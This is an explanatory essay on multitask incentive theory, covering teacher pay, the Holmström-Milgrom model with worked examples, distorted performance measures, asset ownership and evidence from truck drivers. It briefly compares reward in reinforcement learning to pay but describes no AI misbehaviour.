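# Multitask incentives and the neglect of hard-to-measure investment

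## What is an incentive problem, and what changes when a job has several parts?

An incentive problem arises when one party pays another to do work and the two want somewhat different things. If the payer could see all of the work, it could state what it wanted and pay only for that. In practice it sees some of the results and has to guess at the rest. Paying by results suits jobs that consist of one measurable activity, but many jobs don't fit that description. The standard account of jobs with several duties is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which starts from a dispute over how to pay schoolteachers.

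Reformers in the United States wanted to link teachers' pay to their students' scores in standardised tests. They expected teachers to work harder and take a closer interest in whether students succeeded. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills covered by the tests instead of developing students' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. They argued that a fixed wage would serve students better. Rewarding teachers for test scores can also encourage cheating. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to questions in the statewide tests to raise her own performance rating.

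In economics, the *principal* wants work done and sets the pay, while the *agent* does the work and responds to the pay. Here the principal is the school authority and the agent is the teacher. The authority cannot sit in every classroom, so much of the teacher's effort is hidden from it. "Effort" means any choice the agent makes out of the principal's sight, and Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, applied the idea to lawyers, doctors and chief executives as well as employees. Because the principal cannot pay for hidden effort directly, it pays for a *performance measure*, which is something it can record, such as a test score, a sales figure or a count of units made.

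A simple contract of this kind pays a fixed sum plus some amount for each unit of the performance measure. The amount per unit is the *incentive strength*, written α. It is above zero for a *piece rate*, meaning pay per unit of output, and zero for a *fixed wage*, which doesn't depend on output. If the measure is an amount of money, such as sales, an α of one lets the agent keep every extra dollar.

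### One task: effort against risk

Before 1991 most economic theory of incentives dealt with an agent who had a single task. Its central result concerns the tension between protecting people from risk and giving them a reason to take care. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) illustrates this with car insurance. A driver with full cover has less reason to drive carefully, so insurers make the driver pay part of each loss. An insurer that could see every careless act could instead refuse to pay for recklessness and cover genuine accidents in full.

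Employment has the same structure. An employer can usually bear business risk better than an employee can, so a steady salary would suit both if the employer could see the employee's effort. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives the example of a machine repairer who dislikes risk. Careful work makes the machine run longer on average, but luck also affects when it breaks. If the owner can observe the repairer's effort, the best contract pays a flat 1/4 (in the units of the example) on condition that the repairer supplies an effort of 1.

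Now suppose the owner sees only how long the machine runs. The repairer would make no effort for flat pay, so pay has to rise with running time. Under the best contract, the repairer gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it runs for its average time and 1 if it runs three times that long. Even so, effort falls to 1/2. The owner and repairer's combined welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16, because the repairer works less and also bears risk that the owner could bear more easily.

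Stronger incentives therefore bring more effort but expose the agent to more risk, and the best pay balances the two. When pay is a fixed sum plus α per unit, the best α lies between zero and one. It is lower when the agent dislikes risk more or when luck or measurement error makes the performance measure noisier, and higher when the agent responds more strongly to pay. An agent who did not mind risk and had enough money could pay the principal a fixed fee and keep everything the work earned.

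Another result of the 1979 paper, the *informativeness principle*, is that pay should depend on any signal that adds information about what the agent did, however imprecise. For example, a chief executive's bonus should take account of rival firms' share prices, because they help distinguish good management from a good year for the industry.

Tests of the trade-off between risk and incentives have given mixed results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to the economics prize Holmström shared with Oliver Hart that year, cites research on chief executives that found stronger incentives where performance was easier to measure, and other research that found the reverse or no relation. One difficulty is that people who mind risk least may choose volatile jobs and accept variable pay there, which hides the predicted pattern. Daniel Ackerberg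 and Maristella Botticini found this kind of sorting in farm contracts from Renaissance Italy, where less risk-averse tenants grew the riskier crops. Once they allowed for it, their data agreed with the theory. The trade-off is therefore probably real but hard to see in raw comparisons of pay.

### The puzzle of fixed wages

If risk were the only obstacle, strong incentives should appear wherever output is easy to count, because pay based on an accurate measure depends little on luck. Workers do respond to such pay. The economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44 percent when an American car-glass company moved from fixed pay to piece rates. About half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there.

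Yet fixed pay is common. In *How Prevalent is Performance-Related Pay in the United States*, Gittleman and Pierce (2013) estimate that nearly two-fifths of hours worked are in jobs with some performance-related pay, and that this share is declining. Bonuses are also often small. They make up about 3.5 percent of total gross pay in the US, according to HR Grapevine (2026), a trade publication, although the figure is roughly a quarter for people who earn more than $250,000. In 2024, about 51 percent of employees in construction and in manufacturing received a bonus, compared with 18.6 percent in education, the lowest share of any sector.

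Holmström and Milgrom found a sharper version of the puzzle in fast food. Companies such as McDonald's and Burger King then owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest to independent owners, who ran them under the company's name. Franchisees paid the company at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit, although sales were just as easy to record there and the restaurants were otherwise very similar.

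Risk alone explains this badly. Cautious people may prefer to be salaried managers, which could explain a weaker incentive but does not readily explain the lack of one. In the simple model, the best α shrinks to zero only as the risk, or the agent's dislike of it, grows without limit, and a restaurant's takings are nowhere near that uncertain.

### Several duties at once

When a job has several parts, pay affects how the agent divides attention among them, as well as rewarding hard work and distributing risk. For example, a factory worker might make parts and also maintain the machine that makes them. A piece rate gives the worker a reason to make more parts, but it also means the worker gives up more earnings for every minute spent cleaning and oiling the machine. The firm may get more parts this month but have a worn-out machine next year.

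A principal who cares about the neglected duty can pay for it, using whatever poor measure exists, or lower the pay on the duty that competes with it. If no measure exists, only the second option remains. In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the principal can measure the competing duty perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom's model shows when this happens. Opponents of test-based pay had already reached the same conclusion without the mathematics, and economists have since tested their prediction in trials of teacher bonuses.

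When a job has several tasks, a principal may do better to leave an accurate measure out of the pay formula, because paying on it would draw the worker's attention away from tasks it does not capture. The plain reading of the informativeness principle, that ignoring a good measure is always a mistake, holds only for jobs with one task. The right piece rate for making parts also depends on what else the worker is supposed to do, so a principal cannot determine it by studying the making of parts alone.

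The case for flat pay depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that people do a reasonable amount of work on flat pay. Holmström and Milgrom suppose that workers take some pleasure in their work up to a limit, and need extra pay only to go beyond it. Otherwise, workers on a fixed wage would neglect all their duties equally. The second is that the duties compete for the worker's time or energy. If teaching arithmetic made it easier for the same teacher to teach reasoning, a bonus for arithmetic scores would help both, and the case for test-based pay would be stronger. The dispute about teachers therefore depends partly on facts about classrooms that can't be derived from a model.

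The worry is older than the model. In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published the essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of its examples is the university, where society hopes for good teaching but rewards publication. Holmström regards the essay as a fair warning that offers few alternatives, and suggests that the American bank Wells Fargo could have benefited from it. The bank measured its branch managers' performance daily and rewarded them for selling more products to each customer. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more from the damage to its reputation.

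Tying pay strongly to a partial measure of performance can cause two different problems. At Wells Fargo, managers raised the measure through an activity of no value. Opponents of test-based pay for teachers feared that teachers would drill for the test, which is useful work, and neglect other useful work.

Boettger and Greer (1994) disputed Kerr's diagnosis of folly in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward system that looks inconsistent may be deliberate. The multitask model also allows for this, since a principal that values the measured duty highly enough may rationally accept some neglect of the other. The model adds a way to work out how much neglect a given reward will cause, and when that neglect is too great to accept.

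### Investment and exploration

Two kinds of work are especially likely to go unrewarded. *Investment* here means effort that adds little to current output but raises what the agent can produce later. A baker who closes early to service the oven bakes fewer loaves that day so that the oven will still heat evenly next winter. Learning a skill and building a tool are also investments. *Exploration* means trying options of unknown value to learn about them, rather than exploiting the best option already known. A commuter who tries an unfamiliar road to work will probably take longer that day, but if the road turns out to be faster, it will save time on every later trip.

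Both are hard to measure, partly because the benefit comes late. The baker's careful servicing shows up in the accounts months later, mixed with everything else that has happened to the bakery, and by then the baker may have left. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a similar problem in companies, where a manager whose bonus depends heavily on short-term earnings may give up profitable long-term investments because they lower earnings now and pay off far in the future. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith made a similar argument about sharecroppers, tenants who hand over part of the crop as rent. He argued that they had too little reason to improve the land.

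The benefit may also have no market price. Half-worn ovens don't sell often enough to show what last week's servicing was worth. Accountants usually value equipment at its original cost minus a set amount for each year, so a well-kept machine and an abused one of the same age can have the same book value. An owner therefore can't rely on book value to reward good care.

The result of exploration is also uncertain, even when the agent does it well. The commuter may try five roads and find that the old one was best. Judged by travel time, that week looks worse than a week on the usual road, although the commuter has learned something useful. Research and development has the same problem on a larger scale. A company often cannot specify in advance what its researcher should invent, and afterwards it may be unable to prove how good the invention is or how much profit it brought. Paying only for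 successes makes the researcher's income depend heavily on luck, while paying for attempts encourages attempts that nobody expects to work.

These questions also arise when developers train AI systems by *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task many times. A program, a person or another AI model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The developer corresponds to the principal, the system to the agent, and reward to pay. The system cannot spend its reward, but the reward changes how it behaves in later attempts. For a system that writes software, the reward might be the share of automatic checks that its program passes, which need not reflect how easily a human engineer could maintain the program. Whether training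 counts late benefits depends on the *horizon*, which is how many later steps or tasks count when training rewards an action. Suppose the system spends the first part of a job writing a tool that would speed up the next twenty jobs. If the horizon ends with the current job, training counts only the time the tool saves on that job, and the later savings count only if the horizon extends to those jobs.

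## How does paying for one task draw effort away from another?

Holmström and Milgrom derive the neglect of unmeasured duties from the fact that putting more effort into one duty may make it harder to put as much into another. Their model consists of the agent's efforts, their cost to the agent, their value to the principal, a performance measure and a pay rule.

Suppose a teacher has two tasks. Task 1 is teaching the basic skills that a standardised test covers, and task 2 is teaching students to reason. The teacher chooses how much effort to give each, t₁ and t₂. The teacher's private cost, C(t₁, t₂), is the money value of tiredness and of the other things the teacher could have done with the time. C is convex, meaning that each further unit of effort is harder to give than the last. The benefit to the school authority, B(t₁, t₂), is also measured in money.

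The authority sees a test result, x = t₁ + ε, but not t₁ itself, and it has no record of t₂. The term ε stands for luck and measurement error. It averages zero, and its variance σ² is larger when the test is noisier. Pay is αx + β, where α is the incentive strength and β is a fixed sum.

Luck affects the test result and therefore pay, and a cautious teacher values an uncertain income at less than its average. In the model this difference, the *risk premium*, equals ½rα²σ², where r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. Doubling α quadruples the premium. The job is therefore worth αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ² to the agent. The principal does not mind risk and gets B(t₁, t₂) − αt₁ − β.

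Adding the two amounts cancels out pay and leaves the *surplus*, B − C − ½rα²σ². Both parties gain from the α that makes the surplus largest, and they can use the fixed sum β to divide it.

### The agent's choice

The agent takes α as given and adds effort to task 1 until one more unit would cost as much as it pays. Write C₁ for the *marginal cost* of task 1, which is the cost of a little more effort there, and C₂ for the marginal cost of task 2. The agent's choice then satisfies

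α = C₁ and 0 = C₂.

Task 2 is unpaid, so the agent works on it only until more effort would become a burden. That amount of effort can be well above zero. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) assumes that workers on flat pay do some of both tasks because they care about their employer or would be bored doing nothing. Single-task models usually leave out this unpaid effort because including it would not change the best contract. With two tasks it matters a great deal, because a bonus for one task can eliminate the unpaid effort on the other.

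C₁₁ is how fast the marginal cost of task 1 rises as the agent does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same for task 2. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of one task adds to the marginal cost of the other. The tasks are substitutes when C₁₂ is positive.

Suppose the authority raises α and the tasks are substitutes. The teacher spends more effort on basic skills, which makes lessons on reasoning more tiring and raises their marginal cost above zero. Those lessons earn no bonus, so the teacher cuts back on them until their marginal cost is zero again. Each unit of effort added to task 1 reduces effort on task 2 by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. This leaves more energy for task 1, so the teacher responds more strongly to the bonus. Hong and colleagues show that t₁ rises by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) for each unit of α, which is always positive when the cost is convex.

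These conditions do not include the noise σ², so at a given α, an accurate test draws the teacher away from reasoning just as much as a noisy one. Accuracy can even make the neglect worse, because a principal who thinks only about the measured task will set a higher α when the measure is more accurate.

### The best rate

To find the best α, follow a small increase through the surplus. Each extra unit of t₁ is worth B₁ to the principal and costs the agent C₁, which equals α. It also removes C₁₂/C₂₂ units of t₂. Each of those was worth B₂ to the principal, and giving it up saves the agent nothing, because the marginal cost of task 2 is zero. Meanwhile the risk premium grows by rσ²α for each unit of α. At the best α the net gain from the extra effort just equals the growth in the risk premium:

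(B₁ − α − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) = rσ²α.

Solving for α gives the formula in the 1991 paper, which applies when the agent does some of both tasks:

**α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).**

The numerator is the value of a unit of task 1 minus the value of the task 2 effort it displaces. The denominator reduces α to allow for risk. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the formula becomes B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁), the rule for a job with one task. If the measure has no noise, the denominator is one, but α is still below B₁ whenever the tasks are substitutes.

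The numerator can also be negative, which would mean charging the agent for good results. An agent who can freely spoil a result would do so to avoid the charge, and the principal would gain nothing by charging. The best α is then zero, even for a useful task with a perfectly reliable measure.

### A worked example

Suppose that the private cost is

C = ½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + ½(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1)

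and that the measure has no noise. On a fixed wage the agent does one unit of each task, which costs nothing. Here C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so every unit added to task 1 takes half a unit from task 2. The agent's two conditions are

(t₁ − 1) + ½(t₂ − 1) = α and (t₂ − 1) + ½(t₁ − 1) = 0,

and they give t₁ = 1 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 1 − 2α/3. Substituting these efforts into the cost function gives a cost of 2α²/3. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit to the principal, the surplus is 2 + 2α/3 − 2α²/3. If task 2 is worth 2 per unit, it is 3 − 2α²/3.

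| α | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Surplus if task 2 is worth 1 | Surplus if task 2 is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed wage) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

When both tasks are worth 1, the best α is 0.5, as the formula predicts (1 − 1 × ½). An α of 1 pays the agent the full value of each unit of task 1, which would be right if task 1 were the whole job. With two tasks, it leaves the parties no better off than a fixed wage does. Effort on task 1 more than doubles, though, so a principal who looked only at the measure would think the scheme had worked very well.

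Holmström explains why lowering α a little from 1 raises the surplus. At α = 1, the last unit of effort on task 1 is worth only what it costs the agent, so giving it up loses almost nothing, while the effort that returns to task 2 is worth much more than it costs. At α = 0.9, for instance, the surplus is 2.06.

If the principal could also measure task 2 perfectly and paid 1 per unit for each task, the agent would do 1.67 units of each and the surplus would be 2.67. The possible gain over a fixed wage is therefore 0.67, and the best contract on task 1 alone achieves a quarter of it. Noise reduces the gain further. When rσ² is 1, the best α falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the surplus is 2.10.

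When task 2 is worth 2, the formula gives α = 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so the principal does best to ignore the measure of task 1, even though the measure is perfect and the task is useful. Setting α to 1 would cut the surplus from 3 to 2.33. If task 2 were worth 3, the formula would give α = −0.5, and a principal who could not charge the agent for good results would again pay a fixed wage.

### When the tasks help each other

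The conclusion reverses if effort on one task makes the other easier. If the last term in the cost function has the opposite sign, so that C₁₂ is −½, the agent does 1 + 4α/3 units of task 1 and 1 + 2α/3 of task 2, and a bonus for the measured task raises both. With both tasks worth 1, the best α is 1.5 and the surplus is 3.5, compared with 2 on a fixed wage. The principal pays more for a unit of task 1 than it is worth because the bonus also raises effort on task 2.

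Whether paying for one task draws effort away from another depends on whether the tasks help each other in the agent's cost C, not in the result. Suppose that students who know their arithmetic get more out of lessons in reasoning, but that those lessons are no easier for the teacher to give. This interaction belongs to the benefit B, which does not enter the teacher's pay. Holmström and Milgrom point out that the formula for the best rate includes the interaction between tasks in C but not the one in B. Defenders of a bonus for basic skills therefore have to argue not only that basic skills and reasoning reinforce each other in the student's mind, but also that teaching one makes teaching the other easier for the teacher.

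The model is harder to use than the formula makes it look, because C₁₂ describes how an agent experiences the work, which the principal seldom knows. Two principals with the same measure and the same aims could be right to choose very different rates if only one of them employs people for whom the duties compete.

### When a fixed wage is best

In the worked example a fixed wage is best only if task 2 is worth at least twice as much as task 1. Proposition 1 of the 1991 paper gives a case in which a fixed wage is best whatever the relative values. It concerns a contractor who is remodelling a home. Delays are frequent and can be very disruptive, yet homeowners seldom write a bonus for timely completion into the contract, although such clauses are common in commercial construction. Finishing on time is the measured task, t₁. The unmeasured task, t₂, covers courtesy, attention to detail and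 helpful advice. (The original proof numbers the tasks the other way round.)

The proof uses three assumptions:

- Effort on the two tasks is perfectly interchangeable for the contractor, so the cost depends only on the total, T = t₁ + t₂.
- The contractor works willingly up to some total T̄ greater than zero. The cost C(T) is lowest at T̄, and only effort beyond that point needs extra pay.
- The unmeasured task is essential. With no courtesy or care at all the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, so B(t₁, 0) = 0 for every t₁. Otherwise more effort on either task raises B.

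Under a fixed wage (α = 0), the contractor works T̄ in total and does not mind how it is divided between tasks, so the homeowner can ask for the most valuable division. The surplus is the positive benefit of that division minus C(T̄), with no risk premium.

The contractor finds an hour of work equally burdensome on either task, but when α is positive only hours on task 1 raise pay, so the contractor spends none on task 2. The benefit is then zero. The surplus is −C(T) minus the risk premium, which cannot exceed −C(T̄) because C is lowest at T̄. A fixed wage gives a larger surplus.

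If α is negative, the contractor loses money by being punctual and therefore spends no time on task 1 and T̄ on task 2. The homeowner could ask for the same division under a fixed wage without paying a risk premium. So a fixed wage is at least as good as any other rate. The argument holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and the measure of timeliness is perfect.

Under these assumptions, a one-cent bonus draws all effort away from task 2, just as a thousand-dollar bonus would. It is hard to believe that any real contractor would respond this way, and the result follows from the assumption that the tasks are perfect substitutes. When the tasks compete only in part, as in the worked example, a small bonus does little harm and may do some good. Proposition 1 is best read as the extreme that contracts approach as duties compete more closely for the same hours.

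The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that task 2 is essential. If a punctual but careless job were worth something, the homeowner might prefer to pay for speed and accept the carelessness. Few principals would give up safety in this way. Holmström mentions that BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive before the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration is easy to record, but strict compliance with safety rules is hard to monitor, and a short delay in repairing a backup system can look almost harmless. Holmström treats the pressure for results as one likely cause of the spill among many.

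The contractor must also be willing to do some work, T̄, without a bonus. If T̄ were zero, no contract based on timeliness could make the job worth doing, because a bonus would bring only effort on timeliness, which is worthless by itself.

Some principals can measure the second task, but only poorly. A firm that cares about its reputation can collect customer feedback, though unhappy customers are more likely to complain than happy ones are to send praise. If the tasks are perfect substitutes and the principal needs both, it has to pay the same rate for each, since otherwise the agent would do only the better-paid one. If quantity is measured perfectly and the measure of quality has noise σ₂², the best common rate is B′/(1 + rσ₂²C″), where B′ is the value of one more unit of total effort, divided well between the tasks, and C″ is how fast the marginal cost of total effort rises. This is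 the single-task rule with the noise of the worse measure. As that noise grows without limit, both rates fall to zero.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest that a bonus for speed is safer in commercial construction than in home remodelling because commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality. They acknowledge that the lack of completion bonuses in home remodelling has at least one other explanation. Homeowners often change the design while the work is under way, and such changes would nullify a clause about the completion date. The home contractor example therefore illustrates the model but is only weak evidence for it.

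A principal may also leave out an incentive because even a small one carries a fixed cost. Suppose the agent dislikes even the first unit of effort on a task, so that the marginal cost at zero effort, C′(0), is positive. To get any effort, the principal must set α above C′(0), which makes the risk premium at least ½r·C′(0)²·σ² however little the agent does. If a minor task isn't worth that much, the principal does better to drop it.

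### Precise measures of the wrong thing

In all these cases the measure accurately tracks one useful task but omits another. George Baker, in papers published in 1992 and 2002, examined a different problem, which is that a measure can be free of noise and still count the wrong things. In Holmström's simple version, the measure is x = t₁ + t₂, but the principal values only t₁, so B = t₁. Effort on task 2 is then manipulation, which raises the measure without creating value, as with the fake accounts at Wells Fargo.

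Suppose the agent's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂², where t₁ is real work and t₂ is manipulation. An agent paid α per unit of x sets both efforts equal to α, so the surplus is α − α². The best α is ½, which gives a surplus of ¼. If the principal could pay for t₁ alone, the surplus would be ½. At an α of 1, the agent does exactly as much real work as the principal would want, but also an equal amount of manipulation, and the surplus is zero. The principal bears the loss, because the fixed sum has to be high enough for the agent to accept the job.

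The same calculation works for any mixture. If the value to the principal is p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ and the measure is g₁t₁ + g₂t₂, the best rate is (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²). If (p₁, p₂) and (g₁, g₂) are drawn as arrows from the same point, the share of the possible surplus that the best contract captures is the square of the cosine of the angle between them. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the share is one half. The contract captures all of the surplus when the arrows point the same way and none when they are at right angles, however precise the measure is.

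A more precise performance measure can be less aligned with the company's interests. Holmström observes that employees tend to like accounting measures they can control, such as costs, but that these are often too narrow to reflect the value an employee creates. An employee's own costs may be easier to record accurately than the company's share price, but cutting them may do the company little good.

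In Baker's original version, the agent often learns something about the situation before choosing what to do, and the principal does not. A salesperson may know which customers will stay for years and which will return the goods next month, but the measure counts both sales the same. Holmström and Milgrom show that their model covers this case if effort in each situation counts as a separate task. A principal who cannot tell the situations apart is in the same position as one who cannot tell the tasks apart.

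### How much depends on the assumptions?

The unmeasured task lowers the best α even in the worked example, which has no noise, so the argument does not depend on risk aversion, although r and σ² appear in the formula. It does require that the principal cannot observe B well. Otherwise, letting a risk-neutral agent keep all of the benefit for a fixed fee would solve this problem too. Holmström and Milgrom add that the penalty for noise could equally come from an agent who manipulates the measure. With a suitable cost of manipulation, the best incentives would be the same.

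The evidence for a trade-off between risk and incentives is mixed, but this does little to weaken the claim that pay for one task draws effort from another. Canice Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) explains why incentives are often stronger in more uncertain settings. As Holmström reports the explanation, the uncertainty is about which action is most productive, not how well the principal can measure results, so the principal gains from an agent who responds to conditions. Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) reviews six models of incentives that leave out risk, including ones in which the principal gets what it pays for instead of what it wants.

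The assumption that pay rises in a straight line with the measure is harder to defend at first sight. Many real schemes pay a lump sum for reaching a target, and in theory, stranger schemes could do much better than linear pay. James Mirrlees showed in a paper completed in 1975 that when the noise follows the normal distribution, a principal can come as close as it likes to the ideal outcome by paying a flat wage and punishing only terrible results, very harshly. A result that bad is almost conclusive evidence of slacking, so a hard-working agent runs hardly any risk of punishment.

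No employer pays this way, and Holmström traces the problem to the assumption that the agent chooses effort only once. Real agents adjust their effort as they see results accumulate. A salesperson who is far from the monthly target near the end of the month, or who has already reached it, may push sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus. Under a straight-line scheme, one more sale earns the same amount on any day, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying it.

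In 1987 Holmström and Milgrom proved that the simple model, which assumes linear pay and a single choice of effort, gives the same answer as a richer model that assumes neither. In the richer model, the agent chooses effort continuously while watching the results build up, and the principal can base pay on the whole history. The best contract pays a fixed sum plus a constant rate on the final total, and the agent responds with constant effort. The theorem requires that the agent's dislike of risk not change with income, that the cost of effort be equivalent to money, and that the noise be normal and equally large at all times.

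Other economists have derived straight-line pay from different assumptions. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) consider an agent who can freely gamble with output, making it more variable without changing its average. A scheme that pays especially well for very good results encourages such gambles. If the agent is indifferent to risk and the law or the contract protects them from large losses, the most profitable scheme that deters gambling is a straight line. Holmström also cites Gabriel Carroll's 2015 work, in which straight-line pay guarantees the principal a minimum payoff when the principal knows little about what the agent can do.

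Even if these results failed, most of the argument about neglect would still hold. Under any scheme that pays more for better results, a little more effort on task 1 raises the agent's expected pay, and the agent weighs that gain against the burden of the extra effort. Straight-line pay makes the best rate easy to calculate, but the diversion of effort does not depend on it.

The single choice of effort limits the model more seriously. Holmström and Milgrom consider it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where profit builds up from steady effort, though they admit to stretching it further. In their 1987 theorem, the agent faces the same tasks at the same cost throughout. Earlier work never makes later work easier, so the model has no natural way to represent a skill that takes weeks to learn and stays useful for years. The value of learning that skill can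 enter only as a lump within the benefit B, as if the principal received all the future gains at once.

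## What happens to investment and exploration when only current results are paid?

When a worker on a piece rate also looks after a machine, the worker's output is recorded, but the effect of that care shows only in how long the machine lasts. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, how to pay such a worker depends on who owns the machine.

### Who owns the oven?

Suppose a baker puts effort t₁ into baking and t₂ into looking after the oven. Baking brings in sales worth B(t₁), which the till records with some error. Looking after the oven raises its value by V(t₂), which no performance measure captures. As in the home contractor example, the baker finds the two tasks equally tiring and willingly works up to a total of T̄ without extra pay. Whoever owns the oven gains or loses from any change in its value, including changes due to luck, such as a hidden fault.

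If a bakery company owns the oven, the baker is an employee. Any α above zero rewards baking alone, so the baker spends no effort on caring for the oven. On a fixed wage, the baker does T̄ of work and divides it as the company asks. The best contract for an employee is therefore a fixed wage (Proposition 2 of the 1991 paper), provided that T̄ of work, divided well, creates more surplus than any amount of work on one task alone. This condition is milder than in the home contractor case, where a job without care was worth nothing.

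The danger is reversed if the baker owns the oven and sells bread to the company. The baker then keeps V, the value of the oven, so a fixed payment would lead the baker to maintain the oven and bake no bread. The company therefore has to pay for output. If luck affects neither the sales record nor the value of the oven, an α of one is ideal, because the baker then receives the full value of both tasks.

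To see the size of the effects, let the baker's cost be ½(T − 1)², where T is total effort, so T̄ is 1. Let B be 2√t₁ and V be 2√t₂, and suppose the till records sales exactly.

| Arrangement | Effort on baking | Effort on the oven | Surplus before any cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, fixed wage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| Employee, α = 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 2.36 |
| Owner, α = 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.36 |
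| Owner, α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

The owner with strong output pay does twice as much work as the employee on a fixed wage and divides it just as well. An employee can never match this, because a fixed wage brings out only the effort the baker gives willingly. But the owner's income rises and falls with the value of the oven. If the baker dislikes this risk enough that the risk premium exceeds 0.67, the parties do better with a salaried baker and a company-owned oven. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an agent should own the equipment when the agent does not mind risk much, luck has little effect on the equipment's value, and the principal can measure output accurately.

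The strict result, a wage with no output pay, follows from assuming that the two tasks are perfect substitutes. If the tasks are only partial substitutes, an employee may earn some commission, but always at a lower rate than an owner. The economist Oliver Williamson had already observed that companies give employees weaker incentives than they give independent contractors. Holmström and Milgrom explain this without assuming that companies measure output poorly.

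Their account also fits the fast-food puzzle. A franchisee owns the restaurant's future profits, so has good reason to protect its condition and reputation. Tying the franchisee's pay closely to current sales balances that interest. A salaried manager has no such stake, and a bonus on sales would draw attention away from upkeep. The same reasoning may explain why a magazine pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage.

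Holmström and Milgrom's other evidence comes from the American electronic components industry, where many firms use their own salespeople in some districts and independent sales agents in others. In studies by Anderson and by Anderson and Schmittlein, the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure each salesperson's sales, for instance because people sold in teams. Most factors proposed by rival theories, such as the need for specialised training, had no significant effect, although the need to handle confidential information did. In-house sales forces were also more common where the job involved more work that did not produce immediate sales, such as promoting new products. The model predicts this pattern if salespeople also build customer loyalty, which nobody can measure.

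These comparisons show that weak output pay and company ownership go together, but not that neglect is the reason, because nobody recorded how well the restaurants were maintained or how loyal the customers were. Holmström and Milgrom themselves offer another explanation for the sales evidence. An employer can forbid its staff to sell competitors' products, and this control is most useful when the employer cannot measure and reward their sales.

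### Truck drivers and their trucks

Trucking offers a closer test. Some American drivers own their trucks, while others drive company trucks. Around 1990, a new device made it possible to measure part of how well drivers cared for their trucks. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) uses this change to examine how measurement affects ownership.

A truck wears least when its driver keeps a steady, moderate speed. Drivers may prefer to go fast and then take a longer break to rest or visit friends, since they still arrive on time. Before the new device, a company knew when its truck arrived but little about how the driver had treated it on the way. The problem is worse on long trips, where drivers can make up more time by speeding. Drivers who own their trucks pay for the wear themselves, so they have a reason to drive gently.

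Ownership also gives the driver more bargaining power over the return trip. A dispatcher, who assigns trucks to loads, usually finds a return load only after the truck has set out. A company driver who refuses the load has to quit and find another way home, while an owner can refuse it and drive to another customer, a convention the trade calls "no forced dispatch". Dispatchers may therefore avoid arranging pickups with tight deadlines, owners may spend time looking for other loads to improve their bargaining position, and both may waste effort haggling. A trucking company could try to buy the right to assign loads without buying the truck, but Baker and Hubbard point out that it would then have an incentive to choose loads that are hard on the engine, because the driver would bear the cost of the damage.

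On-board truck computers recorded speed, acceleration, braking and fuel use. The simplest kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500 in 1992. More expensive systems could also report a truck's position and carry messages between driver and dispatcher. Hardly any trucks had a computer in 1987, but by 1992 nearly 35 percent of company-driven trucks that usually worked 500 miles or more from base had one, compared with about 10 percent of owner-driven trucks.

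Baker and Hubbard analysed US Census surveys covering 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. In 1987, owners drove 14.6 percent of the trucks. The share was 21.1 percent among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base and 11.8 percent among those that usually worked 50 to 200 miles away, as expected if ownership matters most where drivers have the most freedom. By 1992, the overall share had fallen to 10.1 percent.

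To test whether the computers contributed to this fall, Baker and Hubbard divided the industry into narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans based in California. The owner-drivers' share fell most in the segments where computer use grew most. A rise in computer use from none to 20 percent of trucks was associated with an 8 percent fall in the owner-drivers' share, and a 15 percent fall on long hauls. At that rate, the computers account for slightly more than a quarter of the overall decline.

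Companies might also have bought computers in segments where driver ownership was falling for some other reason. Baker and Hubbard therefore made a second estimate using only differences in computer use that came from the type of cargo. Carriers of petroleum and chemicals, for example, had reasons to install computers that were unrelated to ownership, such as proving to insurers that their trucks were driven safely. By this method, computers account for about half of the decline.

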